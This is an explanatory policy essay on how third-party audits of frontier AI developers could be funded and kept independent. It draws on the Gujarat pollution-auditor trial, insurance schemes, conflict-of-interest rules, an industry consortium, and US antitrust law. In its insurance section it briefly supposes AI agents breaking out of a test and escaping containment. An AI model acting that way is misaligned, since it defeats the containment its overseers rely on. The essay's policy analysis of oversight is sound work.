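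Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls this the weakest of the three proposals it compares, though Fathom campaigns for a rival system of government-licensed verifiers.

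### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

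The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

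Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

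- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

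Near the end of the second year, to compare the two groups, the researchers also ordered repeat readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers. In the repeat readings, 59 per cent did. Many auditors had apparently made up numbers just low enough to pass.

| | Old system | New system |
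|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely shown as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings really in that range, according to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the dust figures show that some auditors were still skewing their results. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held up when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

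About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Honest audits probably changed behaviour at the dirtiest plants because the regulator was likely to act on them there. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases when the plant was at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the plant was less than 50 per cent over.

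Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced all four together. The bonus for accuracy seems to have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would learn to collude with the people who check them.

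In 2015 Gujarat began using software to randomly assign auditors to polluting plants across the state. The plants still pay for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor, and the price is now fixed, according to J-PAL.

### From factories to frontier models

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit than Gujarat, where the researchers had more than 13,000 readings from auditors' reports. If six AI developers each bought four audits a year, repeating 20 per cent of them would mean about five repeat audits. Divided among three auditors, that is fewer than two each, which is too few to show who is accurate.

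Random assignment would also cost more for AI audits. A pollution auditor can move to a new textile plant and use the same equipment, but an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in such settings. The auditor would have more time to become friendly with the company, but neither side could end the relationship over a bad report.

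Checking an auditor's work against a second team's is even harder when there is no physical measurement to compare. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get about the same number, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. A bonus for matching the second team might then encourage auditors to give the most conventional answer.

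Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that may suit AI better: whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For example, an outside body could have engineers hide a flaw in a test copy of a model and see which auditors find it. Auditors who are good at finding planted flaws may not be as good at finding real ones, but their work could at least be checked against a known answer.

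The effect on pollution may not carry over to AI audits at all. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, but under the White House pledge, a developer faces no official penalty for a bad audit.

The Gujarat trial is therefore much more useful as an argument against letting developers choose their auditors than as a guide to measuring auditors' accuracy, because random assignment and a fixed fee don't depend on having a physical quantity to measure.

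### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to the model in which the audited company pays its auditor. The White House accord of September 2026 instead leaves developers to bring in outside auditors themselves. There are at least four other ways to pay auditors.

A regulator could charge developers a fee, put the money in a pool, and assign the auditors. This option is the closest to the Gujarat system, and a developer couldn't withdraw its money after a bad report. But the auditors would need to please the regulator, which is a problem if the government wants its national companies to look safe.

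The industry could run the pool itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie expected this to come to about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. One large contribution could pay for a year of basic audits at six developers. The money would be easy to raise, but the auditors' independence would depend on who controls the fund, since companies that individually dislike an auditor may also reject it as a group.

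Customers could pay for audits, for example through a surcharge on AI services for banks and hospitals. They would want accurate results about the risks they face. But *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) argues that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product. A hospital has reason to pay for testing whether a model gets drug doses right, but much less reason to pay for testing whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon. Each customer would also prefer that other customers pay for the audits.

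Insurers have a more direct reason to want the truth, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

### Insurance instead of hired auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making insurers the auditors. The law would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before offering a policy, an insurer would examine the developer, perhaps with help from a specialist evaluator. Insurers would lose money on claims if they set premiums too low and lose clients to competitors if they set them too high.

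The insurer would have money at risk for the whole term of the policy, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring the developer, and it could make cover conditional on fixing problems. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which would give them a reason to be open. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil thinks it could do this without judging whether any model was safe. That may be optimistic, since choosing a sensible minimum requires some idea of how much damage a model could do.

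Insurers have played this role before. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. Car insurers in the US fund crash tests, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that they also encourage safer driving through training programmes and devices that monitor drivers.

Many insurers doubt that they can price AI risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology seemed too much of a "black box". According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), nobody has an independent way to tell frontier developers with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones.

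Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, not the exact probability of a disaster. He points out that they insured satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and formed pools to insure nuclear reactors in the 1950s. He also cites insurance against cyberattacks, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that this market took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never developed good ways to verify their customers' security, so they could charge for risk but did little to reduce it. If AI insurance developed the same way, it would not replace auditing.

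The problem is worse for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more money than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. The disaster would bankrupt an insurer with $10 billion, but the insurer's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, so it has a financial reason to worry about 1 per cent of the expected damage. Experience would also be slow to correct the insurer's estimate of the risk. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100, the insurer would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim.

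Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Every frontier developer could also owe a share of the damage if any one of them caused a catastrophe, as US nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages against a company for a disaster it almost caused.

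Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay fees based on their risk, which would let the government influence their behaviour directly. But as Trout acknowledges, a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, largely reduce catastrophic risks too. This is plausible for AI agents that break out of a test, since an escape could cause anything from a small insurance claim to a disaster. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens may prevent no ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little financial reason to check that it works. Insurance could pay for much useful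 auditing, but someone else would have to pay for the audits that matter most for preventing catastrophes.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

Other rules can reduce the pressure on auditors, regardless of who pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend several from established professions, including public registers of auditors' financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

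One rule would restrict auditors from selling consulting and other services to the companies they audit. An auditor could still point out a problem, but another firm would have to sell the solution. The rule is simple to enforce and the evidence for it is fairly good, though it would be hard on small audit firms that need the extra income.

They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. A ban on joining a company soon after auditing it would deal with cases like the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. It would also make audit work less attractive, because developers are the main alternative employers. Disclosing conflicts is much less burdensome, but it leaves readers to guess whether a conflict affected the result.

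Another suggestion is for lead auditors to sign their findings personally. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved financial audits. In AI, signing could also discourage lead auditors without conflicts of interest from putting their names on work done by a subcontractor that has them.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that new partners catch errors their predecessors missed. But new auditors also know less about the client. Gujarat's old system already had rotation, qualification requirements and the threat of being struck off, and auditors still filed false readings on a large scale. Such rules seem to achieve little when the client picks the auditor and nobody checks the work.

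Raji and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to think about the whole audit system, which they divide into five parts. The first is what to audit. A national system for reporting AI incidents would direct auditors to likely problems, and each audit would have a question precise enough to answer, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule in housing law. "Is there bias?" is too vague.

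To keep auditors independent, Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. An audit oversight board would decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell other services, and would discipline those who broke the rules. The board could also vet auditors for access. The researchers consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Auditors can have access without being given the model. In US government tests of face recognition, for example, companies run their software through a special interface, so the testers get results but not the code.

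The fourth part is professional standards. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to state licensing, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of workers and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

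Finally, auditors would file every report in a register, with summaries available to the public or to approved readers, so a company couldn't hide a bad audit. Companies might get some time to fix problems first. The PCAOB, for instance, keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm addresses them within 12 months.

Raji and colleagues were writing mainly about software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The wide pool of auditors they propose would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy of frontier AI, where few journalists could get permission to see a model's weights or its answers to questions about weapons. The oversight board and the register would be easier to apply to frontier AI. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation or the industry itself should bring these reforms about.

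## How could an industry consortium give auditing a home and a mandate?

Someone has to set up a central fund or an oversight board for auditors, and the AI companies could do it themselves. They could found a consortium, pay into it, and make independent audits a condition of belonging. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. A lasting supply of audits needs steady money, shared criteria, guaranteed access, and someone with the authority to order an audit.
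2. No single company or auditor will supply all four.
3. A consortium can supply them by making them conditions of membership.

If all three premises hold, auditing could get a permanent home without waiting for a legislature.

### Where the idea came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that a coalition of interested parties study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made a more specific proposal, meant to let rival developers stop work together if a model turned out to be dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes their four options. Developers could pause voluntarily, sign a joint agreement to pause, or be required by law to pause. Or each developer could sign a separate contract with the same "mutual auditor", who would test every frontier model.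 If a model failed, its developer and all the others would stop certain work.

A mutual auditor is close to a consortium, since one auditor examines every company and each company's promise affects the others. But the contracts are separate, so no joint body sets the criteria. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposed boards to set audit standards, partly to keep national efforts from overlapping. Felstead later suggested, in a footnote, exploring whether a mutual auditor could also act as a standard-setting authority.

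The companies took up similar ideas in 2026. In June, Anthropic published a policy framework that called for standards, licensing and pooled funding for independent evaluators, according to Fathom. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head, Hassabis, proposed a US standards body that would test frontier models under federal oversight and be funded mostly by the industry. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint body before Amodei called on them in September to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after that call. The companies were modeling the body on FINRA, which oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

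### Do the premises hold?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a single good audit doesn't need all four things in the first premise. But these reviews continue only as long as donors keep giving and Anthropic keeps agreeing, so yearly audits of every developer probably do need all four. The premise also leaves out skilled people. Money will attract some of them, but training a biologist to judge a weapons test takes time.

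No single developer or auditor can impose audits on the whole industry, but outside parties might be able to. A developer can hire an auditor for itself, but it can't write rules for its rivals or open their records. If an auditor refuses bad terms, the developer can hire a less demanding one. Insurers may have more leverage. Brundage told Fortune that those who cover large businesses against interruptions could insist on audits of the AI systems those businesses depend on.

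A state can also order audits. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check every year whether they follow those plans (NYU Stern, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law requires audits but doesn't set shared criteria, because the auditor holds each company to its own commitments. A consortium might therefore be more useful for filling the gaps in such a law than for replacing it.

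The third premise depends on why a company would join and, more importantly, why it would stay. Suppose an audit costs a developer 10 units, counting fees, staff time and embarrassment. Suppose it also gives each of six developers 3 units of benefit, because the public trusts the industry more and accidents become rarer. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

- A developer that buys an audit alone gains 3 and pays 10, so it loses 7.
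- If all six buy one, each gains 18 and pays 10, so each ends up 8 ahead.
- If five buy one and the sixth doesn't, the sixth gains 15 and pays nothing.

All six companies would rather have the agreement than no audits, but each would do even better by leaving while the others stay. A company gains 15 − 8 = 7 units by leaving, so the consortium holds together only if a member would lose more than that by being expelled. A company that expects a terrible report has even more to gain from leaving, and its audit is the one the public most needs. The membership contract could therefore require a long notice period, during which the company would still have to finish its audit and publish the result.

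### What a consortium would and wouldn't fix

A consortium could help with most of the obstacles that have kept an auditing industry from forming, but it would not fully remove any of them.

| Obstacle | What a consortium could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to buy an audit | Require every member to accept audits, so careful companies don't bear the cost alone | Developers outside the consortium |
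| There is no standard job to sell | Adopt one set of criteria and one report format, so that firms can train juniors and compete for the same work | Members' interest in easy criteria |
| Access depends on the client | Write access rights into the membership contract | Members decide together how much access is enough |
| Experts are scarce | Promise several years of funding, so that people can build a career | The time it takes to train them |
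| Six clients are too few | Pay auditors from a common fund | The fund becomes the auditor's main client |
| Nobody can tell careful auditors from careless ones | Compare audits across companies and have a second team repeat some of them | Too few audits for reliable comparisons |
| Auditors can be sued | Have members give up the right to sue over honest findings | Lawsuits from investors and victims |

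The promise not to sue may be the easiest of these to deliver, since companies can make it by contract.

### Four possible designs

"Consortium" could refer to several different kinds of body. The table shows which parts of the auditing mandate each would hold, who could suppress an unfavourable report, and how much a member would lose by being expelled.

| Design | Powers | Who can block a bad report | What an expelled member loses |
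|---|---|---|---|
| Standards writer | Sets audit standards | The audited company, through its contract with the auditor | A vote on future standards |
| Levy fund | Commissions audits | Whoever controls the fund | Its funded audits, though it also stops paying the levy |
| Inspectorate | Carries out audits and probably sets the standards too | The inspectors' managers and the consortium's board | Inspections and any seal of approval |
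| Accreditor | Approves and disciplines auditors | The audited company, by contract; the board, by threatening a strict auditor's accreditation | A say in who may audit |

A standards-writing consortium would be the cheapest kind to run. Its members might agree how many successful attacks in a thousand would refute a claim that a model's safeguards block help with biological weapons. But they would be setting the standards for their own audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that no money from AI companies should influence the definition of "safe" or "tested". The companies could instead pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Expulsion would do a company little harm, because it could keep following the published standard, or at least claim to.

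A levy fund would take the choice of auditor away from the company, as the Gujarat trial did for factories. It would need criteria, but it could borrow them. The main danger is a board of company executives, who could decline to rehire any auditor that had embarrassed one of them. A charter could reduce this risk by fixing budgets several years ahead and letting auditors publish without the board's approval. An expelled company would save money, so expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the missing audit.

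An inspectorate would employ its own auditors. They would learn from one company what to look for at the next, and wouldn't need to negotiate a new contract each time. Hassabis's proposal comes closest to this design. The body he proposes would hire top technical staff, get help from third-party auditors, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

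But the inspectors would work for an organisation funded by the companies they inspect, and a weakness in their methods would affect every audit. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

An accreditor would help buyers recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up a programme with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. They also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. This seems wiser than letting developers accredit auditors. If developers controlled accreditation, an auditor that upset them could lose its accreditation and with it every potential client, whereas an accounting firm that upsets one client can still work for others.

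Of the four options, a levy fund would remove the most obstacles and create the fewest conflicts of interest, as long as people outside the companies wrote the criteria and accredited the auditors.

### What a small levy would raise

Money should be the easy part. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, and a levy of 0.1 per cent would have raised

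$17,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $17 million.

One company's levy for one quarter would therefore pay for a year of basic audits at all six signatories of the White House pledge. Those audits would cost $7.2 million to $14.4 million, leaving at least $2.6 million of the levy.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed level for a year, the levy would raise $68 million. At the cost per person in AVERI's budget, that would support about 146 people, at least twice as many as METR and Apollo Research had between them at the start of 2026. Some of the money could go to checking the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, along with philanthropists, investors and insurers, to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

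Deciding what to base the levy on is harder. Google earns much of its revenue from advertising, so a levy on revenue would have to apply only to AI revenue, and companies could argue for years about what that includes. A levy on computing power or spending, as Koivula and Tlaie proposed, would also reach a developer with a dangerous model but few customers.

The fund could also end up depending on its largest contributor. Even six equal contributors would each supply a larger share than accounting's independence limits allow. The fund could ask members to pay several years in advance, so that a company that left in anger couldn't take its money with it. It could also build a reserve, since a levy on revenue shrinks when business is bad.

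### Would competition law allow it?

Competition lawyers worry when rival companies agree on how they will all behave. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", which means they don't consider any justification for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An auditing consortium could do things that fall under either rule.

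Setting joint standards is the safest activity under antitrust law. Under a US law of 1993, amended in 2004, courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the same law can limit damages against qualifying joint research ventures to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times the loss. A standards organisation can get similar protection if it notifies the antitrust agencies. The 2004 amendment also covers checking whether products conform to a standard, which is quite close to auditing.

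But the amendment protects only organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them. A group of three frontier developers might struggle to qualify. The law also requires standards to be "voluntary", and a standard that members must follow or be expelled might not count.

Standards bodies need such conditions because companies have used these bodies against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, faced competition from plastic and recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit in the national electrical code. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers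 from liability. An AI company could similarly push for a rule that only its own kind of model could easily meet.

Shared audits are also fairly safe if the auditor only examines and reports. A consortium should still keep members from learning each other's prices, costs or release dates through the audit, because competitors could use that information to coordinate. It should also be careful about setting auditors' fees, because if nearly all the buyers of AI audits jointly fixed a low price, auditors could reasonably complain about a buyers' cartel.

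The legal risk rises when an audit triggers a joint decision. With Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, one company's failed test would stop work at its competitors, which Felstead thinks may function like an agreement to restrict output. An independent auditor and objective tests would make the arrangement easier to defend, but not clearly legal. An auditing consortium can avoid most of this risk by not requiring competitors to stop. The auditor would report that a model failed, and each company would decide for itself what to do next.

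A direct agreement to delay models carries the most legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument outright.

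Subscribers filed a lawsuit in September 2026 claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can bring such cases even when federal agencies approve of what the companies are doing.

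Expulsion has to hurt a company enough to hold the consortium together, but the more it hurts, the more it looks like a boycott of a competitor. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of an office-supplies dealer as automatically illegal, but it left room for stricter treatment when a group controls something companies need to compete. Under that test, withdrawing a seal of approval would probably be acceptable, but a court might well object if members also agreed to deny the expelled company computing power.

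### Is an exemption needed?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would provide one. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would protect two kinds of cooperation:

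- Companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI risks, including help with weapons and loss of human control. "Assistance" covers staff, data and computing resources, so it might include contributions to a shared auditing programme. The bill says this protection doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

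In either case, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of what they did served any other purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them, but would have to show that their actions would probably increase AI risk overall. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), offered in the House in June, has similar terms but would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law.

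Google supports the Senate bill because it would let the industry collaborate on standards and benchmarks, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill would keep notices of agreed delays secret, which may be sensible when a notice describes how to make a weapon. But a consortium that wants public trust shouldn't also keep the terms of its agreements secret.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks also submitted their text as an amendment to that bill, but the Congressional Record entry shows only that the Senate set it aside for possible later consideration. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914* (2026) lists the House version as still in committee.

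The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

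Most antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. They were asked about slowing down or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities, which is legally much riskier than auditing. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns within existing law. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

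These experts seem right about auditing. A consortium can write standards and pay for audits without an exemption, as long as it doesn't also decide when its members may release their models. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown if necessary, which would raise the hardest legal question for an organisation that could otherwise avoid it. Arranging any slowdown through a separate agreement or a law would be safer.

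Guidance would still help, because companies may avoid even legal cooperation if their lawyers are unsure about it. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones, according to the FTC. Meanwhile, a consortium could ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of its plans, in which the department explains how it would apply the law to them. A review wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, but it might reassure a cautious company.

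### Developers who never join

A consortium can't audit a company that stays out. Some of the developers that worry people most, including Chinese ones and those that publish their models' weights, may have little interest in joining.

This objection is much stronger against a joint pause than against joint audits. If three American companies stop work, a competitor can overtake them. Audits take some money and staff time, but they still show the public whether those companies' safeguards work, even if Chinese companies aren't audited.

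The consortium needs enough developers for each member to gain more than it pays, but it doesn't need all of them. In the invented example, each member gained 3 units for every audited company and paid 10. With four members, each would still have a net gain of 2, but with three, each would lose 1 and the consortium would probably collapse. Competition from outsiders would reduce members' gains, because companies that skip audits can release models sooner.

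Hassabis would eventually require every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, to pass the tests before deployment in the US. This requirement could cover a Chinese company that wanted American customers. But enforcing it depends on the government's power over the market, which a consortium doesn't have. It would also do little about published weights, since people can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

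ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes it's unclear why China would heed an American standards body. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant if the AI industry funds the body. The Schiff–Banks bill would make Chinese membership harder still, because it lets companies cooperate against risks that include the theft or development of AI by companies under Chinese control. A consortium that relied on the bill's exemption would have trouble sharing its findings with a Chinese member.

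A consortium could at least test models published by companies that haven't joined, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The levy could pay for regular tests with public results, though these would be evaluations, not audits. The consortium would need to apply the same tests and publication rules to its members' models, because members would benefit from a competitor's bad result.

### Can small rivals afford to join?

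Audits cost roughly the same whether a developer is large or small, which favours the large ones. Four basic audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. That would be less than 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 12 to 24 per cent of the annual revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million.

Being audited takes staff time as well as money. METR interviewed about 15 people for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, which would be half the staff of a 30-person startup. A small company may also have to write down procedures that its founders carry in their heads and build a secure way for outsiders to inspect its models.

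Critics suspect that large companies know costly rules can keep out smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the hypothetical example of brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so costly that cheap generics never reach the market. Large developers do have a financial reason to prefer rules that only they can afford, but that doesn't mean every safety rule is a trick.

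A levy proportional to revenue would solve much of the problem of paying for audits. At 0.1 per cent, the startup with $10 million in revenue would pay $10,000 a year, and larger members would cover the rest of the cost of its audits. This is another advantage of the levy fund over a body that only writes standards and leaves each company to pay for its own auditor.

Hassabis would exempt models that aren't at the frontier, including those from startups and universities. His standards body would define the frontier with a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. The exemption would protect most small companies, but it would give whoever sets the threshold a lot of power over newcomers. A low threshold would burden startups that pose little danger, and a high one could exempt a specialised model that was good at biology but mediocre at everything else.

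If a small company builds a model that could help someone make a weapon, it should face the same audit as Google. The consortium can lower the company's costs by paying for the audit and lending the company staff, without making the audit easier to pass.

### Outside seats, public reports and a state backstop

Three additions could make a consortium more trustworthy, and each would deal with a different weakness.

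Giving outsiders seats on the consortium's board would mainly affect who can suppress an unfavorable audit report. Hassabis would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The number of outsiders matters more than which ones are invited, because three outsiders on a board of nine can object to a decision but the other six can still make it. At FINRA, public governors must outnumber industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even such a board can undergo "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift its priorities. It would help if companies had no role in appointing the public members.

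Outside seats could also protect the consortium legally. If small developers, customers and independent researchers had real votes, the consortium would have a stronger case that it has the "balance of interests" US law expects of standards organisations, and large members would find it harder to write rules against small ones.

Public reports would give people outside the consortium some way to judge it. The auditor could publish a summary on a fixed date, and a company that wanted a passage withheld would have to show that publishing it would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. The report should also state what the auditor asked to see and didn't get. Publishing only a list of members wouldn't be enough, because the public might assume that every member had passed its audit.

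Government backing would change the most, because it could give the consortium power over companies that refuse to join. A law could require every frontier developer to be audited, through the consortium or an equivalent, so a company expelled from the consortium would still need an audit. A legal duty would also remove much of the antitrust risk because, as Felstead points out, a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. If the government had to approve the audit criteria, members would find it harder to choose easy ones.

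In the US, such a body would probably need a new statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The SEC has little experience with biological weapons or AI models. The Commerce Department's CAISI knows far more about testing models but lacks that authority.

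Hassabis would start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory once it had proved effective. That would let Congress see a working system before imposing it on anyone. But the compulsory stage might never come, and companies would then get credit for belonging to a safety body that can't make them do anything. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a government, insurer or large customer insists on membership, a company that left would lose little except some goodwill.

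## What industry bodies for AI exist, and do any of them audit?

No industry body audits frontier developers yet. The Frontier Model Forum, the oldest such body, publishes guidance that its members don't have to follow. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would decide who is qualified to audit them, but probably wouldn't carry out the audits. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company has promised to find its own auditor. The US and UK governments have also each planned to work with industry, but neither plan has produced an auditor.

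| Body or agreement | Who belongs | Who pays | Power over companies | Role in auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Its members | None to speak of | Publishes guidance on outside assessments |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Not announced | Not announced | Would write standards and certify auditors; might test models |
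| US watchdog modelled on FINRA (stalled) | Leading developers | Undecided | Would have come from the federal government | Would have vetted models |
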